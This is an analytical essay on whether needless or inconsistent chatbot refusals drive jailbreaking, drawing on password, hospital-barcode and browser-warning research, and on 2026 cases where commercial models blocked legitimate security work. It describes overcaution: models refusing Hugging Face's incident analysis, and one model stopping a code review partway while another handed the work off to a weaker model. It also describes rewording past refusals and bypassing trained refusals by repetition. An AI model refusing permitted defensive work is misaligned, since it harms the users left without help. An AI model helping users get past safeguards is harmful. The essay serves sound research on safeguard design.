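*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of the original study by its own researchers, reports that posts under the altered spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than those of the wider community. This comparison doesn't establish the headline's further claim that banning words makes the problem worse. Stewart and colleagues found that members who stayed longest were the most likely to use altered spellings, so the restrictions may have moved the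 most deeply involved people to the new tags without making anyone worse. The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected them links to help organisations.

The Instagram case shows that people will change their spelling when a restriction depends on spelling. We can't infer from it what users would have done if Instagram had reliably blocked the content itself. They might have given up or moved to another service.

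### Would consistent safeguards prevent this?

Firmer refusals probably wouldn't end jailbreaking altogether. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were testing the limits or having fun, like many in Grosse and Ebert's survey, and firmer refusals might not have deterred them. Inie and colleagues compare jailbreaking to older hobbies such as defeating the copy protection on games, which plenty of people enjoyed even though copy protection generally works the same way from one day to the next.

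They also mention early iPhone owners who broke Apple's restrictions to install pirated software or just to change the background picture. Changing a picture does no harm, so a restriction can be consistent and still seem needless. If people work around chatbot refusals for the same reason, making refusals more predictable won't help much unless the developer also removes the needless ones.

A few curious people who enjoy the challenge may find most of the workarounds, while a much larger group copies them because a needless refusal blocked an ordinary task. If so, reducing needless refusals would mean fewer people copy workarounds, but people would still find new ones at nearly the same rate. Inie and colleagues include "getting around block" as a goal in their initial list of themes, but they don't report whether the blocks were needless or inconsistent. The forum data is just as ambiguous,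 since someone who posts a single jailbreak could be a frustrated user or someone who did it for fun and soon got bored.

We know even less about the people who copy workarounds. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat to build their set of harmless prompts. They looked closely at the 1,200 that had led a test model to produce harmful text and found 54 general-purpose jailbreaks, about 0.3% of the 19,700. The true share could be higher, because they didn't check prompts that had produced harmless text.

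Changes to existing products could help to show which explanation is right. When Anthropic made its biology filter less strict in August 2026, the update reached its own apps before other companies' services. If needless blocks create the demand for workarounds, requests for ways round the biology filter should have fallen first among people who used the apps. If people mainly want a challenge, the update should have made little difference, or they should have moved on to a stricter filter. This test would work like the comparison between Instagram and Twitter, provided that people say which service they use.

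A developer could also run an experiment in which two groups of users get chatbots that refuse the same share of harmless requests. One chatbot would always refuse the same requests, and the other would refuse at random. If the second group pasted in more known jailbreaks, inconsistency would be the likely cause. A third group, whose chatbot refused fewer harmless requests, would show how much the refusals themselves matter. The groups would have to be large, though still small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If 0.3% of users in one group and 0.4% in another pasted in a jailbreak, the developer would need about 55,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

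Finally, researchers could ask people who post workarounds to share their earlier chats. Frustrated users would probably have received a needless refusal shortly before they started looking for a workaround, and most would probably stop once they could get their task done. People who enjoy the challenge would probably be most active when a new model comes out and most interested in the requests it refuses most firmly.

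## What security research says about rules people work around

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how frustrated users get around security and safety rules. Examples include employees who share passwords, web users who click past warnings, and nurses who scan a copied barcode instead of the patient's wristband. This research gives good reason to think that needless or burdensome rules lead to workarounds. It offers much less evidence about inconsistent rules, because a password rule is usually the same every day.

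### Rules that take too much effort

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged the tendency of security departments in the 1990s to blame careless users for weak password security. The study used 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews. About half of the questionnaires came from employees of a technology company. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the history of the field, identifies the company as BT. The cost of resetting forgotten passwords there had prompted the study.

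Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, but the other half left the question blank, so this figure is less reliable than it seems. Half also said they used linked passwords, such as the same name with a different number at the end. One employee said he had to write his password down because the system forced him to change it every month.

Adams and Sasse also claim that having to get around one rule lowers people's regard for security in general. One interviewee reasoned that everyone already knew the password was on a note in the drawer, so the note might as well go on the screen. If chatbot users react the same way, getting around a needless refusal could make them less willing to respect a necessary one. But Adams and Sasse based this claim on what people said about themselves and didn't measure how anyone behaved before and after getting around a rule.

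They also found that most users cared about security when they could see a reason for it. At a construction company where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Whether employees complied depended on the burdens and benefits they expected as well as those they experienced. A compliance budget is the limited amount of effort someone will put into following rules. Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security tasks a day, and the existing rules take nine. A new three-minute rule brings the total to twelve, so the employee has to drop something, possibly an older and more important rule.

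This would explain how a rule that seems reasonable by itself can still do harm. However, 17 interviews can't show how big the budget is, or whether people keep a single budget for all rules or might just judge each rule by how annoying it is.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, tried to work out how much effort security advice is worth. Advice does more good than harm only if

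cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is how much the advice lowers someone's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Take an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. Even advice that prevented every such attack would have to take less than a second a day.

Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, which uses fake messages and websites to trick people into revealing their passwords. Losses of about $60 million a year, spread over 180 million US internet users, came to 33 cents each. At the minimum wage, that equals less than three minutes of a user's time a year. Banks also refunded most losses, so the direct benefit to a user of being careful could be close to zero. Herley concluded that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally.

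The calculation doesn't show that people make decisions this way. It also uses losses that occurred while at least some people were being careful, and losses could be much higher if nobody was. But following security rules does take time. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey of 4,573 employees of the US Department of Commerce, which estimated that changing passwords every 90 days took each of them 12.4 hours a year, or about two minutes a day.

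### When a rule blocks the job

Some security rules stop people from doing their work. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. Of these, 53 said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had responded to such blocks by working outside the rules. Employees passed some of these workarounds on to colleagues. One said that the first trick they learned was how to receive a type of file that the company's systems blocked.

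Thirteen interviewees described people using a colleague's login because getting their own took too long. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems and got it when he was about to leave.

Most of these employees seem to have cared about security. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues call it "shadow security" when security-conscious employees think they can't follow an official rule and make their own version of it. For example, one employee had no encrypted memory stick, so they moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards.

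Kirlappos and colleagues warn that these workarounds can give employees a false sense of security, because they may not understand all the risks. But the researchers advise companies to learn from the workarounds rather than try to eliminate them, since each one shows where an official rule doesn't fit the work.

The counts are rough. The interviewees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. But the interviewers didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, so some people probably kept quiet. Because all the interviewees worked for one company, the study is better at explaining why people work around rules than at estimating how many do.

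### Following the letter of a rule

People can also obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Many organisations make people change their passwords regularly so that a thief with an old password loses access. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested whether this works, using password histories from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months.

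The researchers had only scrambled versions of the passwords, but recovered enough to study 7,752 accounts. For each account, a program made small changes to an earlier password, such as replacing one digit with another, until it matched a later password or ran out of changes to try. The researchers used four fifths of the accounts to find the best order for the guesses, then tested the program on the rest.

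With unlimited guesses, the program found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. Login pages usually allow only a few wrong guesses, but a simpler version of the program found 17% of the passwords in fewer than five guesses on average. These rates may be too high for the university as a whole, because the study left out accounts with no usable password. Even if the program had failed on all of those, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of all accounts.

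When someone had already made a small change of this kind, the program found 63% of their later passwords. People may repeat a workaround because it worked before, or some people may be more inclined to make small changes whatever happened last time. The data can't separate the two explanations.

The study shows that forced password changes often fail to lock out a thief. It can't show that they make passwords weaker, because Zhang and colleagues had no similar accounts without the rule to compare. Habib and colleagues looked for that kind of harm in two online surveys. In the first, they analysed answers from 356 people about their main work password. At the last change, 67% had modified the old password, most commonly by capitalising a letter.

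However, people whose employers forced them to change passwords didn't report simpler passwords, more reuse from other accounts or more lockouts than people without such a rule. The frequency of forced changes also made little difference. The changes seem to have brought neither the harm critics feared nor the benefit employers hoped for. The surveys rely on people's own accounts, and employers with different rules may differ in other ways. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that one annoying rule leads to a general decline in security.

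Hospitals provide an example with higher stakes. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns the nurse if they don't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this check at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, took part in staff meetings and analysed computer logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause.

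Some staff scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they kept on doorframes or on rings attached to their belts. The computer could then confirm a match even when the nurse was with the wrong patient. The causes were often mundane, such as chewed or soaked wristbands, medicines without barcodes, or failing scanner batteries.

In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the medicine check for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses. Some of these overrides will have been justified, for example in an emergency. But the logs don't show when staff scanned a copied barcode, because the computer treats that as a normal check. The override rate is therefore a poor guide to how often staff worked around the system.

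Direct observation gives a much higher figure. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues used records of 5,793 doses given by 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording. They used at least one workaround for 62.7% of the doses.

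The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. For example, an increase of that size would raise the share of doses with a workaround from 50% to 85%. Nurses with more than two years' experience were not clearly more likely to use workarounds than newer ones, as we might expect them to be if nurses learned mainly from their own successes. This suggests that immediate pressure matters more than a long history of getting away with workarounds, although new nurses could have picked up the methods from colleagues within weeks.

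Workarounds can weaken a safeguard without making it useless, even when they are common. An earlier analysis of the Dutch data, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), linked workarounds to medication errors, although a busy shift could cause both. Yet the 2020 paper cites several studies in which errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced barcode checks. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, also found that the checks improved accuracy and consistency, but that a poor fit with clinical work could easily undermine these gains.

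### False alarms

Warnings raise a different problem, because people may stop believing them. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined this in *Cry Wolf* (1984). The "cry-wolf effect" is the idea that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. Habituation is a related effect in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Removing false alarms would solve the credibility problem, but people could still come to ignore accurate warnings that they see often.

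A website can use a digital certificate to prove its identity, and the browser warns the user if the certificate has expired or doesn't match the site. Herley argued that practically all of these warnings were false alarms caused by mistakes at legitimate sites, and found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Sunshine and colleagues (2009), whose work Herley cites, surveyed more than 400 people and found that a majority ignored certificate warnings in a wide range of conditions. Herley suggests that repeated false alarms had effectively trained them to do so.

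But a warning can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. As Herley points out, attackers would rather have no certificate than a faulty one that triggers a warning. The warning may therefore keep attackers from using false certificates, in which case nearly everyone who sees it will be visiting a legitimate site. Similarly, if people with harmful aims know about a chatbot's filter and don't bother to ask, the filter could be preventing harm even though most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

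Field data is also more encouraging than the survey. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million warnings, using data that Firefox and Chrome had collected from their users. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's certificate warnings. In slides on *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings*, Felt reported that users continued past fewer than 5% of warnings about malicious downloads.

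Firefox users heeded about two thirds of certificate warnings, even though, if Herley was right, those warnings were almost never correct. A strong cry-wolf effect should have made that share much lower. The warning's design may partly explain why it wasn't. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings much more often than Firefox users, and Almuhimedi, Consolvo, Reeder and Felt (2014) tested six versions of Chrome's warning to see whether pictures, extra steps or visual style explained the gap.

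The field data counts warnings rather than people, so someone who clicks past the same warning every day adds to the total each time. It also can't show whether someone gave up on a website or opened it in another browser, just as chat logs can't show who switched to another chatbot.

Air traffic control provides a more direct test, because researchers can check whether an alert was correct. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers of a possible collision and found that 45% were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored more of the real conflicts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert sounded.

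These controllers were trained professionals who could check an alert against their own view of the traffic, while a browser user usually can't inspect a certificate and tell whether an attack is under way. This difference may explain why false alarms do more damage in some settings than in others. People who can recognise a false alarm have less reason to distrust every warning, but those who can't may start to ignore them all.

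Chatbot users are somewhere in between. They can be sure a block is a mistake if they only asked what protein is. But if they asked a detailed question about a virus, they may know that their own purpose is harmless and still not know whether the answer could help someone else do harm.

### How far the comparison with refusals goes

People can usually get past a browser warning with a few clicks. An AI refusal has no "continue anyway" button, so the user has to resend the request and hope for a different answer, find wording that works or go elsewhere. Click-through rates for browser warnings therefore can't be used to estimate how often people will get past refusals. They also don't predict how many people will try, because clicking a button takes much less effort than rewriting a request.

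The blocked employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed are a better comparison for AI users who are refused, because they also had a task to finish and had to find their own way around the block. They looked for workarounds and learned some of them from colleagues, and this finding probably applies to AI users too. Consistent with this, about two thirds of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who remembered a refusal said they had tried to get past one.

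Herley's reasoning about effort also carries over, with one change. For a user who thinks only of their own costs and benefits, trying again is worthwhile if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the retry works, V is the value of the answer and c is the effort of trying. If an answer would save ten minutes and resending the request takes ten seconds, the retry pays off whenever it has more than a 1.7% chance of success. A developer would therefore need to make refusals very consistent before resending stopped being worth the trouble. Rewording takes more time, so it needs a better chance of success.

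The compliance budget is harder to apply to chatbot refusals because it concerns small burdens that add up over a working day, and most of the chatbot users Grosse and Ebert surveyed recalled no refusals. But a biologist who used Fable 5 at launch, when its filters stopped almost all biology questions, could have run out of patience within an hour. Researchers could test the idea by comparing similar requests and checking whether people become more likely to retry with each needless refusal they receive in a day.

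Browser warnings and chatbot refusals also differ in who benefits from them. Suppose a browser warning is correct 1% of the time and a user who ignores a correct one loses ten hours. Heeding the warning then saves six minutes on average, which may be reason enough to leave the page. A chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon protects other people, so a selfish user gains nothing by accepting it, even if such refusals are always right.

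So refusals may be easier to dismiss than browser warnings, but most people aren't entirely selfish. Some Sora users, for example, scolded others for making disrespectful videos. Still, good intentions evidently don't prevent workarounds when a safeguard gets in the way of the job. Nurses have strong reasons to protect their patients, yet those in the Dutch study used workarounds for most of the doses.

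Shadow security helps explain how both can be true. People who work around a needless refusal may still believe in safeguards and think they are applying the rule more sensibly than the chatbot did. Sometimes they will be right. But users can judge only their own purposes, and a workaround they post for harmless reasons may reach someone with a harmful purpose.

Browser warnings are a closer match for refusals meant to protect the user, as when a chatbot tells someone in a crisis to seek help. The man who told Tang and colleagues that he should have listened to ChatGPT earlier sounds much like someone who regrets ignoring a malware warning.

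The finding from password research that workarounds are predictable may well carry over to chatbots, but there the predictability would strengthen protection rather than weaken it. When people change their passwords in predictable ways, they help a thief guess the next one. With a jailbreak, the person getting around the safeguard may be the attacker, and predictable behaviour then helps the developer. Piet and colleagues could keep their filter up to date partly because people kept revising the same jailbreaks.

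None of these studies tests whether inconsistency itself encourages workarounds. A password rule doesn't vary at random, and a website with an expired certificate normally triggers the same warning on every visit. People worked around these measures because they were burdensome, seemed unnecessary or got in the way, and a chatbot that refused consistently could have the same faults.

The barcode scanners come closest to an inconsistent safeguard. When the wireless connection is unreliable, a scan might fail and then work a minute later. Koppel and colleagues list such failures among the causes of workarounds, but didn't compare them with consistent failures, such as a medicine with no barcode. A nurse will also recognise a lost connection as a technical fault. A chatbot user who sees a refusal change may think the same, or may conclude that the rule was never serious. These beliefs could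 lead to very different behaviour, and research on scanners can't show which is more common.

It is also unclear whether working around one rule makes people less willing to follow others. Adams and Sasse thought so after interviewing password users, while Habib and colleagues found little sign that forced password changes led to worse habits. Neither study followed the same people over time. The evidence is divided even for passwords, so it can't settle how a needless refusal affects a user's respect for a necessary one.

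## Whether needless refusals weaken the necessary ones

Needless refusals could weaken necessary ones in at least four ways. People could stop reading refusals as a sign of danger, or reword refused requests so often that rewording no longer helps developers spot attackers. They could also lose respect for the rules, or switch to models with fewer safeguards. These effects involve different people, and only some of the effects lead to someone getting help to cause serious harm.

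### A refusal loses its meaning

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. That makes 950 necessary refusals and 9,990 needless ones, so only about 9% of its refusals are justified. A user who assumed that a given refusal was a mistake would usually be right. Even if the developer cut needless refusals tenfold, to 0.1% of harmless requests, the justified share would rise to about 49%.

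But that 9% is a poor guide to what users come to believe, because no user sees the overall share. Someone who asks only harmless questions will find every refusal needless. If the chatbot refuses one harmless request in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, that person will meet fewer refusals but will still find all of them needless.

A refusal's meaning matters most to people who don't know whether their request is dangerous. Suppose someone wants to mix two cleaning products, thinks there is a 10% chance that the mixture is toxic, and asks a chatbot that refuses 95% of dangerous requests. If the chatbot refuses only 1% of harmless requests, a refusal should raise their estimate from 10% to 91%. If it refuses 20% of them, the estimate should rise only to 35%, and the person may well go ahead.

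Research on law gives some reason to think that prohibiting an act signals that it is wrong. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the same act more harshly after learning that it was illegal. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) argues that when a law changes attitudes in this way, the state has less need to enforce it. If refusals work similarly, a chatbot that refuses harmless requests loses some of its influence on users' attitudes.

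However, users may never have given a chatbot's refusal the moral weight of a law, especially if they think a filter reacted to a word. The air traffic study also found that frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. Someone who plans to hurt people already knows the request is dangerous. If refusals do lose their meaning, the likely result is more accidents and little change in deliberate attacks.

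### Rewording stops being a warning sign

What a user does after a refusal can also help the developer judge whether that user has harmful aims. Suppose each request in the same example comes from a different person, and 60% of those with harmful aims reword the request after a refusal, compared with 15% of the others. Then 28% of the people who reword have harmful aims, about three times the share among everyone the chatbot refused.

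Now suppose harmless users learn that rewording often works, and half of them start doing it. The number of harmful users who reword stays the same, but they are much harder to find.

| | 15% of refused harmless users reword | 50% of refused harmless users reword |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users who reword | 570 | 570 |
| Harmless users who reword | about 1,500 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful share of those who reword once | 28% | 10% |
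| Harmful share of those who reword three times | 86% | 14% |

At 10%, the developer learns almost nothing from a rewording, because 9% of all refused users had harmful aims to begin with. Waiting for repeated attempts doesn't help much either. If the chatbot refuses every version and people decide afresh each time whether to continue, as assumed in the last row, a third rewording is now only weak evidence of a harmful aim, though it was once strong evidence.

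This could weaken a necessary refusal even if the filter itself stays the same. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of getting past the filter, and each failed attempt has a chance d of leading the developer to close the account. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time. If harmless rewording hides the attacker well enough to lower d to 1%, the success rate rises to about 50%. An attacker who can easily open new accounts would do better in both cases, so the calculation applies best where accounts are hard to replace.

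The rates in this example are invented, and the published studies don't include real ones. Kireyev found that escalation was more common after a refusal than after an answer, but didn't separate users who meant harm from those who didn't. In the sample of persistent GPT-3.5 users, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Among users like these, retrying is too common to identify the few who are dangerous.

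Developers also encourage some rewording, as Anthropic does on its help page, so they can hardly treat every edit as suspicious.

Instead of counting attempts, a developer could look at what changed between the two versions of a request. Replacing "kill" with "close" makes a harmless aim clearer, while asking for the same dangerous material under a new pretext does not. A check on what the user still wants would therefore keep much of its value even if everyone reworded their requests. Deshmukh and colleagues found that people usually make their edits in a new conversation, sometimes apparently from a different internet address, which makes it hard to find both versions.

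Of the four routes, this one seems to threaten necessary refusals most directly, because it could help an attacker who never cared about the rules. It is also largely untested. Companies say they look for misuse across conversations, but it isn't publicly known how much they rely on rewording as a sign of it.

### Rules lose legitimacy

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people's willingness to obey the law depends at least as much on seeing it as legitimate as on fearing punishment. People are more likely to see the police and courts as legitimate if officers and judges listen to them and apply the rules evenly, which Tyler calls procedural justice. A chatbot that refuses without asking what someone means, and then answers the same request the next day, does neither. Its users might stop feeling obliged to accept any of its refusals.

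Critics accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to see authorities as legitimate, but they doubt that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding. Nagin and Telep challenged this claim in 2017 and reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed the evidence again in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). *The Limits of Procedural Justice* makes the same objection about cooperation with the police. People who already respect the police may judge the same treatment as fairer, so surveys can find a strong link between perceived fairness and compliance or cooperation even if fairer treatment changes nobody's behaviour.

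Experiments can avoid this problem. In a thesis, Posch used a field trial in Scotland and several online experiments, and concluded that procedural justice does play a central part. Nagin and Telep found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes, and they think fair treatment is worthwhile in itself, but they expect only modest effects on compliance. Developers have good reasons to treat users fairly, but this research is a weak basis for predicting that unfair refusals will make people much more willing to seek dangerous help.

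Tyler's theory is mostly about how an authority treats people. Research on whether one bad rule makes people break other rules is more relevant here. Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005) calls this idea the Flouting Thesis and notes that judges and legal scholars had long assumed it without testing it. In the first experiment, people considered laws that most would find unjust, such as one that let the government seize an innocent farmer's property because a marijuana grower had used the land. Two further experiments, one with students and one with members of the public, described a case in which the law failed to punish someone who seemed to deserve it.

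People who had seen an injustice said they were more willing to break unrelated laws, including speed limits and copyright restrictions. Those who acted as mock jurors were less willing to follow the law when reaching a verdict. These results are the best evidence that disrespect can spread from one rule to another. But stated intentions and mock verdicts are easier to change than behaviour, and losing a farm is a much greater injustice than having to reword a question about protein.

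Mullen and Nadler (2008) later measured behaviour in *Moral Spillovers*. People who saw an outcome that violated their moral standards were more likely to keep a borrowed pen. In a second experiment, people who recalled someone else's moral violation cheated more on a task than people in either a neutral group or a group that was merely angry. If the same holds for chatbots, needless refusals will make users more willing to break other rules only if users feel wronged by them, and many are just irritating.

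Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, found that people who saw someone break one norm became more willing to break others, particularly norms that seemed similar. The effect could extend to quite different norms if people had first had a chance to break the original one themselves. AI refusals favour this kind of spillover because needless and necessary ones can look identical to a user, and someone who reads a forum post about getting round a filter can try it at once. But most people can tell a question about a cartoon character from one about a weapon even when the refusals look the same, which may limit the spillover.

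Some users may also push back because they dislike being stopped. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is limiting their freedom want to restore it, and may want the forbidden thing more. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, list such backlash alongside deterrence and social meaning as ways law affects behaviour. Reactance could explain why some users escalate after a refusal, but they may simply still want the answer. The theory also gives no clear reason to prefer consistent refusals, because a firm refusal limits freedom at least as much as an unreliable one. A necessary refusal could also provoke the same reaction as a needless one.

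A loss of legitimacy matters little to someone who is already planning an attack, because that person wasn't holding back out of respect for a chatbot. It could matter more among people who decide whether to post a workaround, report one to the developer or criticise someone for using it. Some Sora users did criticise others for this. If needless refusals made such people less willing to help, attackers would find more workarounds and developers would hear about fewer. Researchers could test this by asking people who had just received a needless refusal whether they would report a dangerous jailbreak, though their answers may again differ from what they do.

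### People leave for other models

Users who give up on a heavily guarded chatbot can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In 2026, cybersecurity defenders described switching to such models after chatbots refused their requests.

The best-documented case began in July, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

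*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate security work. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security group Talos, argues that attackers lose no such time because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse them. Campbell and colleagues make a similar argument. Bianco adds that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't report the length of any delay, and says that AI allowed it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

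The incident is good evidence that needless refusals can hinder a defender, but not that attackers had moved to open-weight models. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, the intruders were models that OpenAI had been testing internally. Bianco notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed their safeguards for the test.

Security researchers made similar complaints that month, but theirs were more directly about inconsistency. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're no villain") (Antipov, 2026) draws on a TechCrunch report from July 23. Industry representatives said that the same request could get a detailed answer, a trimmed one or a refusal on different days, even for people with verified access. Some teams had moved to open-weight models they ran themselves. Chris Thompson, head of the security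 company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models.

Other researchers used AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and didn't see the filters as a serious obstacle. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that buys software exploits, said his colleagues used local models to find and exploit flaws so that the material never left their own systems. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have reason to do this even if commercial models never refused.

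AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a similar case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own software for security flaws. One stopped partway through, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models. Ng doesn't say whether the less capable model could have done the job.

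Nearly everyone telling these stories has a commercial interest in them. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, Talos sells help with security incidents, and Ng's team switched to a tool that Ng had just released and was promoting. The specialists in Antipov's article work for companies that would benefit from looser filters. Their accounts may still be accurate, and Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. But people who were refused and didn't switch have less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these stories how many switched. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often models refuse them, which would provide some figures.

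Refusals are hard to separate from other motives for switching to open-weight models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run these models. Members complained about "paternalistic" filters, and some wanted models for horror stories or erotic role-play. They also wanted privacy, low running costs and a model that wouldn't change without warning. One member calculated that a large job would cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Many found open-weight models hard to set up and less capable, which gives frustrated users a reason to stay with commercial ones.

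Government policy may also have pushed companies towards alternatives to commercial models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned in June that US restrictions on AI models could weaken the country's defences. A company that feared losing access to a commercial model had good reason to prepare an alternative, however often the commercial model refused requests.

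Chat logs can't supply the missing evidence, because they don't show where people go after they leave. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure, but some of those customers would have left anyway.

Refusals would be especially bad for safety if they drove away harmless users and kept the risky ones. One of Kireyev's comparisons offers weak evidence of this. A refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. With GPT-4o mini, the drop was smaller in the general sample (1.0 points) than in the risky one (4.9 points), but both estimates could be due to chance.

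Necessary refusals work as well as before when harmless users leave, but needless refusals can do damage in other ways. A defender who loses time to one during a live attack may suffer more harm. Users who leave may also add to the demand for models without safeguards, which attackers can then use as well. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the trained refusals, each repackaged 2.4 times on average. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, the researchers classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Most of the rest may be harmless, but the figures don't show why anyone chose a model without refusals, so it's unclear how much of this demand began with a needless one.

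### What attackers still face

A safeguard can slow attackers down whether or not they respect it. The requests closest to serious harm also tend to get the most stable refusals, so rewording that gets explicit stories out of a chatbot may fail completely when the request is for help with a weapon. Most people who try again after a refusal probably never make such a request. Even in the invented example where half of the harmless users reword their requests, nine in ten of the people who reword want something harmless.

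Attackers who switch to open-weight models usually have to accept weaker ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in mid-2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on the networks it matched closed models released nearly seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

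A few months with the best closed model, before attackers have anything similar, may be enough for defenders to find and fix flaws. A strict filter on that model can therefore be useful even though open-weight models exist, but the delay does much less good if needless refusals keep defenders from using the model.

The gap also measures only ability. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past these trained refusals just by repeating the task a few times. An attacker could do the same, and no developer is watching for repeated attempts on an open-weight model. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the latest jumps in hacking ability.

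Many people who could download a model without safeguards won't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. People can avoid some of that work by downloading a model that someone else has already altered, but they would still have to find it, run it and accept worse answers. That may be enough to stop someone acting on impulse.

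Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) explains why stopping unskilled people matters. Many doctors know how to poison someone and many virus researchers could make a bioweapon, but few do, because the long training that gives them these skills also teaches them professional ethics. AI can give the same ability to people with neither the training nor the ethics. If this is right, a safeguard can be valuable without stopping every expert. But the argument is weaker for people who already have the training and use AI only to save time.

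### When many needless refusals may be worth it

The harm a filter prevents can be so large that a developer may reasonably accept a great many needless refusals. Suppose a stricter filter blocks n more harmless requests for each additional harmful request that it stops. It is worth using if

q × H × (1 − s) > n × c

where q is the chance that answering the harmful request would lead to the harm, H is the size of that harm, s is the chance that the person would get equally good help elsewhere, and c is the average cost of a needless refusal.

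Suppose answering a request for help with a biological weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs $10 billion, and half of the people who ask would find the same help elsewhere. Stopping one such request is then worth $500,000. If a needless refusal costs a user $2 of their time, the developer could accept up to 250,000 needless refusals for each such request it stops. Under the same assumptions, the limit would be 125 for a request that has a 10% chance of leading to a $5,000 fraud.

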